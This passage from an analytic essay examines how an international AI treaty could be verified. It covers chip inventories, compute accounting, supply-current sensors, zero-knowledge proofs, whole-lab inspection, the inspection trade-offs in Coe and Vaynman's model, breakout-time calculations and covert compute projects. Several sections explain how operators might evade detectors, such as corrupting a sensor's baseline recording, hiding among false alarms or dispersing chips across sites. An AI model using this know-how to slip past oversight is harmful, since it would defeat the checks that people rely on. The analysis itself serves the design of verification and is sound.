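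Inspectors at Votkinsk had eight canister openings a year. If the plant shipped many more missiles than that, then by the same formula eight clean openings would, on their own, rule out only a banned share above about 31%. The inspectors could rely on them because they also measured every suspicious wagon.

Cankaya's fallback is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that the operator ran the declared model on a given request, which reveals nothing else about the model or the request. The inspectors' machines would never handle the operator's data. With one current method, a chip needs about 803 seconds to produce each proof for a model with 13 billion weights. A hundred chips, or 0.05% of the fleet in the example, could produce nearly 11,000 proofs a day. Cankaya estimates by extrapolation that a model a hundred times as large would need about ten times as many chips for the same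 assurance.

### Tests on real chips

Sensors outside a chip might reveal what kind of work it is doing without access to its data. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested whether such methods could withstand deliberate evasion. At least three experiments from 2026 have now tested this.

In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reported a test on a single NVIDIA H200. A probe clamped to the chip's supply cable recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detection program was trained only on current recorded during permitted work, when the chip was idle or running a small language model, and it raised an alarm at anything different. Kimpson then hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among ordinary requests. The program detected all of them, usually within about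 three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The other two experiments, which Kimpson summarises, used programs that had learned from examples of forbidden work. Gargiulo and Kulp distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of chip. But when the programs faced some disguises they had not encountered, detection fell to 48% in the first experiment and 43% in the second. A further test raised Gargiulo and Kulp's rate back to at least 98%. Kimpson's program partly avoids this weakness, because a cheat has to imitate the permitted work closely instead of merely looking unlike training.

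Its weak point is the recording of permitted work, which the inspectors have to make on the operator's chip. Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches that set the alarm threshold. The program then missed one type of hidden training completely and raised no alarm that might have alerted the inspectors to the fault. A test with undisguised training did not reveal the fault either, because the program still recognised that type of training. The inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording very closely. A simple omission is less dangerous. When the recording left out idle time, the program raised an alarm almost constantly whenever the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious.

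These results are encouraging, but the test was an easy one. The model had 168 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who studies the detector and adapts to it. At a rate of one every 8.8 hours per chip, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors couldn't investigate them all in person, and an operator could hide a real violation among them.

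### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Some people think monitoring could begin without this equipment. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could visit the laboratories and data centres, question employees, and read the company's messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they could not change anything. Much of the evidence already exists because, according to the commentary, most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes. There would be too much for the inspectors to read, so they could direct AI agents to search it for possible violations.

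Inspectors with this access could check compliance with rules that can't be checked by metering power, such as a ban on AI systems designing their own successors without human involvement. They could start with the jobs that use the most compute and ask what each was for. They could also check what skills a company is training into a finished model, and compare the model's abilities before and after that training.

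The commentary compares this with American and Russian inspectors counting each other's nuclear warheads. But an inspector of AI research has to judge the purpose of an experiment. Researchers can describe the same experiment as a way to make a model safer or more capable, and both descriptions may be true.

The AI Frontiers commentary reports no trial, and the experience with Huawei suggests that access may be harder to arrange than the commentary implies. Even inspectors paid by Huawei worked with incomplete code for years. A company could also hide something from the official logs by using private computers or talking in person. If the inspectors searched the logs with the company's own AI agents, they would need to know that nobody had instructed the agents to overlook certain projects.

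To detect secret projects elsewhere, the commentary relies on compute tracking. Inspectors would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the declared chips, then check satellite images and electricity use for discrepancies. Whole-lab inspection would also reveal more secrets than any of the technical designs would. The commentary accepts this, arguing that governments can already steal most of those secrets.

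### What each design would miss

| Design | What the inspectors see | What they may miss | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Number and location of declared chips | Undeclared chips, and what any chip computes | Possible almost at once, given access |
| Compute accounting | How operators used their chip-hours | Runs that fit into the unexplained hours | Needs trusted clusters and more research |
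| Current sensors | The type of work a chip is doing | Disguised work, or anything similar to a corrupted recording | Experiments on individual chips |
| Optical boundary | Data entering and leaving a cluster | Short results, and work at other sites | Design and software simulation |
| Whole-lab inspection | Research, staff, code and logs | Work outside the official systems | Uses existing tools, but no reported trial |

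None of these designs can by itself find a project at an unknown site. Cankaya treats hidden data centres as outside the scope of the proposal, and calls them a very important problem whose solution is more political than technical. In practice every design depends on the chip inventory, so an error in the first count carries over into all later evidence.

Improvements in algorithms are harder to observe than chips. If a researcher discovers how to train a model with a tenth of the compute, cameras and meters will not detect any change. Inspectors who read the company's code and talk to its staff are more likely to notice, provided they understand what they find. The parties can then lower the training thresholds, but the inspectors will also have learned the method.

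Small computations are the hardest to monitor. On Yudkowsky's steep landscape, a leader has to keep doing a lot of research to stay ahead, and a long effort leaves traces in electricity use, chip-hours and random samples. If there is a cliff, the last step may be brief and leave few traces. Monitoring might still keep the parties away from the cliff if reaching it requires a large training run that inspectors can detect. If a few chips and a good idea are enough, inspectors would have to watch people more closely than machines.

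## What inspection gives away to a rival

Inspectors who read a laboratory's code to check that it is keeping to a treaty also learn how the laboratory builds its systems. If they work for a rival, the laboratory may prefer to have no treaty. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control in general. It reasons that fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why agreements are so rare, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could open its territory to inspectors, so states must have some other reason not to.

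### Enough access to deter, too much to be safe

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm, and another monitors it and decides how to respond. The following example uses invented numbers and ignores the model's discounting of future payoffs. The two states have 100 to divide. Without a deal, they get into an arms race that wastes 20, leaving 45 for the monitoring state and 35 for the arming state. A deal would save the 20, and the monitoring state could offer all of it as a reward for compliance, so that the arming state gets 55.

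If the arming state cheats, it spends 1 on an attempt that has a 20% chance of producing a weapon and raising its share to 75. If the attempt fails and inspectors notice it, the deal ends and the state's share falls back to 35. If they don't notice, it keeps its share of 55. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once inspectors notice at least 19% of failed attempts. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, they have to notice at least 90%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum detection rate the transparency requirement.

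But inspectors may see where the arming state's defences are weak. Suppose the monitoring state could expect to get 45 from a conflict without this knowledge and 60 with it. It will then keep the deal only if the deal gives it at least 60. The arming state can expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 42 to it if the chance of success is 20%. Together they need 102, but there is only 100 to divide. The limit on how much access is safe is called the security requirement. If deterring cheating takes more access than that, no deal is possible.

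Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always make a deal, however decisive the weapon. That would favor a treaty on a winner-take-all technology, but the conclusion assumes that a cheat has only a modest chance of success before the other side can react. With the numbers above, a 60% chance is already too high, because a state would then expect to gain from cheating even if inspectors noticed every failed attempt. The chance might be that high if a single discovery could suddenly give the cheat a decisive advantage.

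### Palaces, battleships and missile factories

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the United Nations inspectors looking for them. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

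Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies could count them and the treaties needed no inspectors. A factory that made civilian planes, by contrast, could soon make bombers. Britain opposed the inspections that a wider agreement would have required, partly because they would have revealed how little war material it had in stock, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Revealing this would have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against a German attack.

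In the early 1980s, during the talks that led to the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept such inspections either. Later in the decade, the negotiators reduced the number of sites and devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), inspectors also had radiation detectors that distinguished missile types by the neutrons they gave off, but no comparable measurement exists for AI.

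The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Domestic politics and real conflicts of interest also contributed to that spending, so the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of it. The INF talks are the best evidence because the same two states rejected one inspection plan and accepted another, although the Soviet leadership had changed in the meantime.

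### Missiles, fermenters and model weights

Inspectors have to see more to verify limits on some technologies than on others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe this with two variables: distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and integration, which is how widely and deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and if the technology is also highly integrated, a close look is likely to expose many things unrelated to the treaty.

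Ballistic missiles in silos are easy to distinguish from civilian technology, and satellites can see the silos. Biological weapons are at the other extreme. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the building around it may contain valuable commercial processes. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international verification, though Daley also blames disputes over export controls and biodefence.

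Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, places AI computing between the two. A large cluster of chips is as visible as a missile base, but the same cluster may run commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Closer inspection of the cluster therefore gives a rival more information.

| What inspectors see | What a rival could learn |
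|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | How much computing a state could mobilise, and where its bottlenecks are |
| Records of chip use over time | How often a laboratory runs experiments, and how reliable its machines are |
| Code and research logs | How to build the system, and which ideas failed |
| Model weights | The system itself |

An inspector who copies a model's weights can run the model, and one who copies the training code may be able to make a better one, whereas counting missiles doesn't enable anyone to build them. In Iraq, the evidence inspectors wanted was in the same palace as the secrets, but here the file they need to inspect is itself the secret. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nothing limits the copying of weights the way physics limits the spread of fissile material. Once inspectors have copied a secret, the owner can't recover it by expelling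 them. A hostile state could also keep a list of vulnerabilities like the one Huawei's inspectors compiled in Banbury, and use it for attacks.

### When a leak serves the treaty

Whether such leaks defeat a treaty's purpose depends on which of Yudkowsky's landscapes the parties are on. Where progress is steep but has no cliffs, sharing technology stops anyone from dominating. There, an inspector who takes the leader's methods home narrows the gap, much as a clause requiring sharing would. But the leak has to reach all the serious contenders. If only one of them learns the leader's methods and keeps its own secret, it may become the next leader.

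If a small technical advance can give one party a decisive lead, every leak may bring another party closer to making that advance. A rival could spend two years reading everyone else's research, withdraw from the treaty and make the final advance alone, starting from the best methods any party had found. If it had also copied the weights of the leading model, it could skip the training run that monitors were most likely to notice. The inspections would then have shortened the time it needed to break out.

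Nobody knows which landscape AI is on, so the parties may disagree about whether a particular leak is harmful. A party that is behind has reason to describe the landscape as merely steep, because it would gain most from seeing the leader's work.

### Better monitoring, better spying

Better instruments may let inspectors check more while intruding less, but Daley describes this as only half of their effect. An AI system that can find a forbidden training run in a mass of records can also infer other things from them, especially when it combines them with satellite images, job advertisements and research publications. A party must also consider what a rival could infer from the same stored records years later, with better systems.

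He expects a feedback loop. A party that fears these inferences restricts the data it hands over, which makes the other side less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear.

The standard for how much verification is enough is partly political. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each number reflected a government's judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, not a seismological finding. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

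Daley's remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. Monitors should be able to separate information about whether a party is complying from everything else they might learn, by technical means as well as by rules. The inspected party should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Inspectors' promises to ignore what they happen to see would not be enough. Daley regards it as conjecture that AI monitoring could meet this requirement against a hostile state.

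He argues for the loop from past negotiations and does not estimate how strong it would be. The factory sensor used under the INF Treaty reduced both the uncertainty and the exposure, which suggests that the loop can also run the other way. The sensor made the inspectors' view both narrower and more reliable, whereas a better system for searching a laboratory's entire records would only make it more reliable.

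### Giving the inspector an answer without the evidence

Harack (2026) is more optimistic in *AI Verification* and argues that new tools could let states and companies show that they follow rules without exposing their secrets. Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem for warheads. An inspector wants to know that an object is a real warhead, but the radiation measurements that would confirm this may reveal its design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports the first working version of a complete measuring chain that limits the information revealed without any digital logic, firmware or programmable part. This removes the need to check digital hardware for hidden functions.

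Trained models are far too complicated for a device like that, so the proposals for AI rely on cryptography, protected chips or sealed rooms.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of a claim. In a standard illustration, a party claims to have coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, and it wants to keep the colouring secret.

1. The party swaps the three colours around at random, colours the map and covers every country.
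2. The inspector chooses a border.
3. The party uncovers the two countries on either side, and the inspector checks that their colours differ.
4. They repeat this with a new random swap each time.

If the party is lying, at least one border is wrong. On a map with 100 borders, the inspector has at least a 1% chance of finding a wrong border in each round, so the chance of the lie going undetected for 1,000 rounds is at most about 0.004%. An honest party gives nothing away, because the inspector only sees two different colours in random order. Mathematicians can translate any claim that a computer could check against a secret record into a map of this kind, though practical systems use faster methods.

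Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that such proofs could cover the training of leading models, where regulators now depend on what developers report about themselves. The computation required is a serious obstacle, because proofs are already slow for single requests to a finished model, as Cankaya's figures show, and training takes vastly more calculation. Programming errors in proof systems have also let dishonest parties prove false statements.

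Even a proof that reveals nothing else can give away secrets through the statement it proves. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) warns that a public specification may be so detailed that it uniquely determines the secret system, and describes avoiding this systematically as an open problem. If a treaty banned a particular training method, for example, the parties would have to describe the method to prove that they weren't using it.

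**Confidential computing.** A chip can hide a running program from the machine's operator and release only an agreed result. *Building trust in proprietary model benchmarks using cryptographically secure environments* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August 2026 what Google DeepMind calls the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model. One aim is to stop a model from seeing the test questions in advance. The organisations in that test were cooperating, whereas rival states would again have to find a chip they both trust.

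*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) puts an AI auditor inside such an environment, where it reads a private codebase and answers an outsider's true-or-false questions. A limit on the number of questions restricts the leak to about 80 bits per session, at one bit per answer. This protects the weights very well, since a model with 70 billion weights stored at 16 bits each contains about 1.1 trillion bits and would take some 14 billion sessions to copy. Ideas contain far less information, however. A rival that already knows the field could list a million possible methods and identify the right one with twenty well-chosen questions.

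**Sealed audit rooms.** It is safer to fix the questions in advance, as in the sealed room of Cankaya's optical boundary. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, the verdict that leaves the room covers only whether the request was within the treaty and whether the calculation gave the recorded result. If both sides expect nearly every verdict to be "compliant", a rival learns very little even from thousands of them.

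The room still has to process sensitive material. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as the FLOP used to train a model, are too coarse to expose covert development, and that inspectors need evidence about individual computations. Meeting the transparency requirement therefore takes more access, and the room has to keep what this exposes from leaking. That depends partly on guards, cables and wiping procedures, and a hostile state would look for weaknesses in all of them.

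An independent inspectorate could serve the same purpose if it reported only whether a party complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could remove the trade-off in principle, but both sides would have to believe that the inspectorate was impartial and that the other hadn't infiltrated it. The United Nations teams in Iraq were supposed to be independent, but the United States used them to gather intelligence.

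Researchers have only begun to measure how much these methods leak. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks and found ways to reduce it. He cautions that this doesn't establish filterability for a whole monitoring system facing a state. A state can repeat its questions, combine the answers and add information from its spies, so using all six tasks may be unsafe even if each is safe on its own.

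### If the secrets are already stolen

The AI Frontiers commentary that proposes whole-lab inspection argues that states need not wait for such tools, because inspectors would reveal little that a rival couldn't already steal. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and post breakthroughs on company message boards. Foreign agencies can bribe or threaten employees, break into networks or plant spyware in hardware before delivery.

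In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that had already lost its secrets would have less reason to refuse inspectors, but also less to bargain with. In the earlier example, inspection ruined the deal by raising the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict from 45 to 60. Suppose theft had already raised them to 60 and cut the arming state's to 25. Expelling the inspectors and arming openly would then be worth only 34 to the arming state. The two states would need 94 between them, so a deal would be possible again, but the arming state would get at most 40 instead of 55.

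The commentary describes plausible routes for theft but gives no figures on how much states have stolen or how quickly. A thief may get only last year's method, or a model's weights without the research that led to them. Inspectors with permanent access to the work logs would see everything as it happened, including failed experiments that could save a rival months of work. They might also learn about a company's military contracts, which the rival may have failed to steal.

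There is also some tension in the argument, because if spies can see so far into a laboratory, they should notice many violations themselves, and the parties would have less need of inspectors. Monitoring is harder than theft, since a spy needs only one good source to steal a method, while a monitor has to notice every important project. Even so, better spying weakens the case for giving inspectors full access to the laboratory.

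Laboratories can also improve their security. The commentary predicts that this will remain enormously difficult, and that if one country raced ahead, its secrets would leak until its rival caught up. On a steep landscape, such leaks might be enough to prevent domination. Near a cliff, a laboratory may need to keep only one discovery secret for a short time, and few people need to know about it. A government that believes it could keep such a secret will regard open access for a rival's inspectors as a large change.

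## Whether cheating would be detected in time

A violator doesn't have to keep its secret for ever, only until the other parties can no longer stop it. Before then they have to notice the violation, satisfy themselves that it is real, agree on a response and carry it out:

time to detect + time to confirm and decide + time to act < breakout time

A treaty can fail even if its inspectors discover every violation, because they may discover a forbidden training run only after someone has finished it and copied the model. Daley points out that such a discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

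### Deadlines for nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world, estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. It uses these estimates to set "timeliness goals", the time within which inspectors should notice that enough material for one bomb is missing.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
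|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure chemical compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The deadlines for detecting a theft only roughly match the time needed to turn the stolen material into bomb parts. A state that stole plutonium metal could have the parts weeks before the theft had to be noticed. Governments have tolerated this gap because one bomb doesn't put its owner beyond everyone else's reach, but a discovery at the edge of one of Yudkowsky's cliffs might do so.

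The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran also lengthened the breakout time, here meaning the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials put it at two to three months before the agreement. The negotiators aimed to extend it to at least a year and keep it there for ten years. Iran agreed to remove about two thirds of its installed centrifuges and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. If Iran objected to an inspection of a suspicious site, the dispute could last at most 24 days. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later expanded its enrichment. In July 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put the breakout time at one or two weeks.

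Breakout time therefore depends partly on the terms of a treaty. Inspectors have more time to detect cheating if the treaty requires parties to stop well short of the dangerous technology.

### A worked example

If breakout takes six months and the other parties need two months to confirm a violation, decide what to do and act, they have to detect it within the first four months. Suppose the chance of discovery is the same every day and discovery takes two months on average. The chance of finding nothing for four months is then e⁻², so the chance of stopping the violator is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. This is just short of the 90% needed to deter a party that has Yudkowsky's payoffs and would lose 100 by failing.

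If breakout takes only three months, the chance of detecting cheating in time falls to about 39%. Halving the breakout time cuts the time available for detection from four months to one, because the response still takes two months. In general, with breakout time *B*, response time *R* and average detection time *D*, the chance is 1 − e^(−(*B* − *R*)/*D*), or zero if the response takes at least as long as the breakout.

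| Breakout | Response | Average time to detect | Chance of stopping the violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 months | 2 months | over 99% |
| 6 months | 2 months | 2 months | 86% |
| 6 months | 2 months | 1 month | 98% |
| 6 months | 1 month | 2 months | 92% |
| 3 months | 2 months | 2 months | 39% |
| 3 months | 2 months | 1 month | 63% |
| 3 months | 1 month | 1 month | 86% |
| 2 months | 2 months | any | 0% |

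If a breakout takes three months and a response takes two, inspectors would have to detect violations within 13 days on average to have a 90% chance of detecting one in time, and within a week on average to have a 99% chance.

The timing of inspections has to be unpredictable. With a visit every four months, a violation that starts on a random day occurs two months before the next visit on average, but a violator who knows the schedule can start the day after a visit and complete a three-month breakout before the next one.

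The example also assumes that evidence of every project eventually turns up. If one project in five is hidden so well that nobody ever finds it, the 86% falls to 69%. Even with unlimited time, the inspectors could not do better than 80%.

Two months may also be too short for the response, since early evidence is often ambiguous. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is cheating. Its monitoring raises an alarm in 90% of cases if the rival is cheating, and in 10% if it isn't. After one alarm, the chance that the rival is cheating is only 32%. A second, independent alarm would raise it to 81%, but a cheating rival would keep working while the government waited. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of AI Futures Project's Plan A, argues that the plan describes in detail how governments would see all use of compute but contains no decision procedures. Without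 them, nobody can estimate *R*.

### Ten times normal speed

Breakout time shortens if AI systems do the research. A violator that needs 30 months at the ordinary pace would need three months at ten times that pace. At fifteen times it would need two months, so a response that takes two months would come too late even if the cheating were detected immediately. At ten thousand times, the speed of the uploads in Yudkowsky's example, it would need a little over two hours.

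This is why Shulman and Armstrong thought that rivals only a few months behind could be many technological generations behind. AI might also help inspectors detect cheating sooner by searching records faster. It would speed up the response less, as long as people have to weigh the evidence and take responsibility for acting on it.

A treaty's start date matters a great deal. In *Additional Research for Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures team calls covert projects "much more worrying" if the agreement begins after AI systems have automated coding. A covert project could then use those systems from its first day.

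### How much computing a state could hide

In *Introducing Plan A*, AI Futures Project expects the United States and China to trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because the chips sit in very large data centres or appear in sales records. It calculates that a covert project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* similarly puts about 99% of the relevant compute in large data centres that governments could declare.

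According to a passage quoted under *Additional Research for Plan A*, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement and the United States enforced the rules competently. The median estimate equals the computing power of about 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips. These figures don't account for the chance that someone finds the project later.

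These figures are shares of the world's compute. If China owned a tenth of it, an evasion involving 1.4% of the total would involve 14% of China's own chips.

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 1.5 million hidden H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 minutes. The MIRI draft prohibits training above that amount. Inspectors could hardly interrupt such a short run, so they would have to find the chips beforehand. But a model just above the limit would not let anyone dominate the world. In AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, a fictional company used 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP to create its superintelligent AI, by one reader's count in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The hidden chips would need about two years to perform that many operations. Because the MIRI draft sets its limit so low, a long time would pass between the first violation and the dangerous result.

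Chip smuggling provides some evidence about how much hardware can be hidden. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so less than half of the median estimate is publicly documented. American intelligence agencies may know of more, and a treaty that gave inspectors access to Chinese data centres should detect more. Still, a large stock of smuggled chips would make the first inventory under a treaty much harder to trust.

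### Power stations, tents and people who talk

A covert project on this scale would need about 2.1 gigawatts of electricity, assuming it used 1.5 million H100s at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling. That is about three times the 691 megawatts used by Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Although part of Prometheus is in weatherproof tents, Epoch AI could still estimate its capacity from land-use maps, gas turbine permits and aerial images of cooling equipment. Newer chips need less electricity for the same work, but probably not so little that a single site could escape notice. However, a state hiding a site would not publish the permits and might put the cooling equipment somewhere less visible.

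A cheating state could also divide the project among many sites. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 398* that DeepMind researchers had found a way to train a model across several data centres with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. If a state spread 1.5 million chips over 300 sites, each would have 5,000 chips and use about 7 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a commercial data centre. Satellites would be much less useful for detecting such a project. But 300 sites need more technicians, suppliers and guards than one, any of whom might reveal the project.

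*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists the obstacles AI companies would face if they tried to automate their research in secret. The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know and the importance of what they know. If 500 people know about a project and each has a 0.1% chance per month of giving it away, the first leak comes after two months on average, as in the worked example. If only 50 people know, it comes after 20 months on average, and the chance of stopping a six-month breakout falls from 86% to 18%.

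AI systems that replace researchers may therefore help a violator both by shortening the breakout and by reducing the number of possible informants. A state can also choose loyal staff and threaten their families, which a company usually can't.

Published forecasts of detection are rare and depend heavily on judgement. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures team considers a covert project with about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the agreement. The team member gives it around a 10% chance of reaching "top-expert-dominating AI", which outperforms the best human experts, undetected before 2040. *Additional Research for Plan A* adds that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

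Detection could be slow even if the 10% forecast is right. Suppose the agreement begins in 2029, as in the scenario, and the chance of discovery is the same every month. If inspectors have a 90% chance of finding the project within eleven years, they would take nearly five years on average to find it. If the response then took two months, they would stop a six-month breakout only about 7% of the time. The forecast is reassuring mainly because the AI Futures Project expects a covert project to be slow.

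### Learning from everyone else

Yudkowsky feared that a party might withdraw from a sharing arrangement but still follow what the others publish. If that party can use all the shared research, even a small private contribution puts it ahead of the rest of the world.

Plan A makes this easier, because it requires AI companies to publish their research so that outsiders can judge how safe it is. AI Futures Project accepts that a covert project would read all of this research. *Additional Research for Plan A* responds that algorithms spread to covert projects but chips do not. Plan A therefore lets legal AI systems improve mainly through more compute and heavily restricts progress in algorithms.

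How well this works depends on how tight the restriction is. A covert project with a thirtieth of a leading laboratory's compute needs algorithms thirty times as efficient to match what that laboratory could do when the treaty began. If published algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the project can match it after about three years without any discoveries of its own. If they improve by only 30% a year, the project needs about thirteen years.

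Tom Davidson, an AI strategy researcher at Forethought, objects that the additional legal compute is "dry tinder" because its owners could quickly redirect it to the forbidden research if the agreement broke down. A party might therefore do better to leave openly than to cheat in secret. Everyone would notice at once, but if its declared data centres hold 30 times as many chips as it could hide, they can do in one month what a covert project does in 30. A response that took two months would be too slow. Letting legal compute grow therefore makes the treaty more fragile if a party withdraws, even though it makes the treaty safer against secret projects.

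Algorithms might also improve suddenly. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader expected researchers to discover a method so efficient that an AI could surpass humans on modest hardware. Another pointed out that if both governments knew such a method, each could run many superintelligent AIs without the other noticing. A reader of *Additional Research for Plan A* noted that if a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the median covert project already has enough hardware to match more than a million brains.

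The AI Futures team replied that leaps of this kind have been very rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs, and their failure so far suggests that the problem is hard. Another reader agreed and estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute. If so, most published advances would help a covert project much less than the calculation above assumes. How much progress depends on large-scale compute is probably the most important open question about covert projects, since a better inventory of chips can't make up for a wrong answer.

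A similar but smaller problem, which Daley mentions, is that reasoning models can gain new abilities without a new training run when their users let them compute for longer. A party could therefore comply with every training limit and still make a model it already has more capable.

### How steep progress looked in 2026

Nobody has measured the breakout time for a decisive advance in AI. The closest evidence concerns how far AI has taken over AI research, whether capabilities are growing faster as a result, and how long a leading developer stays ahead.

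In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter claiming that the companies were close to fully automating AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the claim and found some support for it. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time (five to seven days). METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, made a simple forecast that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Early in 2026, AI Futures Project reported that AI coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than it had expected.

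The tasks that AI systems cannot do limit how much they speed up research. If they instantly complete 80% of the work and the other 20% takes as long as before, research becomes five times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, they would have to complete 90%. Some of the remaining work may consist of experiments that occupy thousands of chips for weeks, which would hold back a covert project with few chips sooner than a leading laboratory. A tenfold speedup is therefore less likely in a covert project than in the declared data centres, where monitors have a better chance of detecting it.

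Capabilities have not clearly started to grow faster. IFP reports that Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had begun a steeper trend, but these are one company's results for its own products. If the steady trend continues, three months of hidden work would yield about three months of progress, and a project with a thirtieth of the compute would fall behind instead of breaking out. Its breakout time would probably be several years, which is long enough for even a mediocre detection system to catch it.

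Leads have also been short. GPT-4 led its rivals for about a year after its release in March 2023, and since then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have repeatedly overtaken each other. Models that anyone can download have not been far behind. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released the comparable R1 for download four months later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

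If small leads quickly grew into large ones, the leading developers should have pulled away by now, and they haven't. This suggests that a lead of a few months has not yet been decisive and that breakout times are therefore still long. But rivals caught up partly by reading the leaders' papers, hiring their staff and using their products, none of which they could do with a covert project. Public releases are also weak evidence of what a company is using internally. And with so many developers close behind, inspectors have more possible violators to watch.

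The main dispute is whether automated research will sustain its own acceleration. Suppose AI capability doubles in six months, on some agreed measure, and the better AI then completes the next doubling in 80% of that time. If this pattern continues, the first ten doublings take almost 27 months and the next ten take less than three. If each doubling instead takes 25% longer than the one before, because the easy discoveries come first, ten doublings take more than sixteen years. The two cases look similar at first, so the steady trend up to August 2026 doesn't rule out the faster one.

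IFP thinks a dramatic acceleration becomes more likely as companies approach full automation, but that full automation might only sustain the present trend. Developers may run short of data. AI systems may also improve mainly at problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics, and much less at messy real-world problems.

The parties would have to design a treaty without knowing which estimate of breakout time is right. Suppose they see a 70% chance that breakout takes a year and a 30% chance that it takes three months. If they took an average of two months to detect a violation and another two months to respond, as in the worked example, they would stop a violator about 81% of the time, and almost all their failures would come from the shorter breakout. Cutting the average detection time to one month would raise the success rate to 89%, and also cutting the response time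 to one month would raise it to 96%.

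## Enforcement, and the power it gives the enforcer

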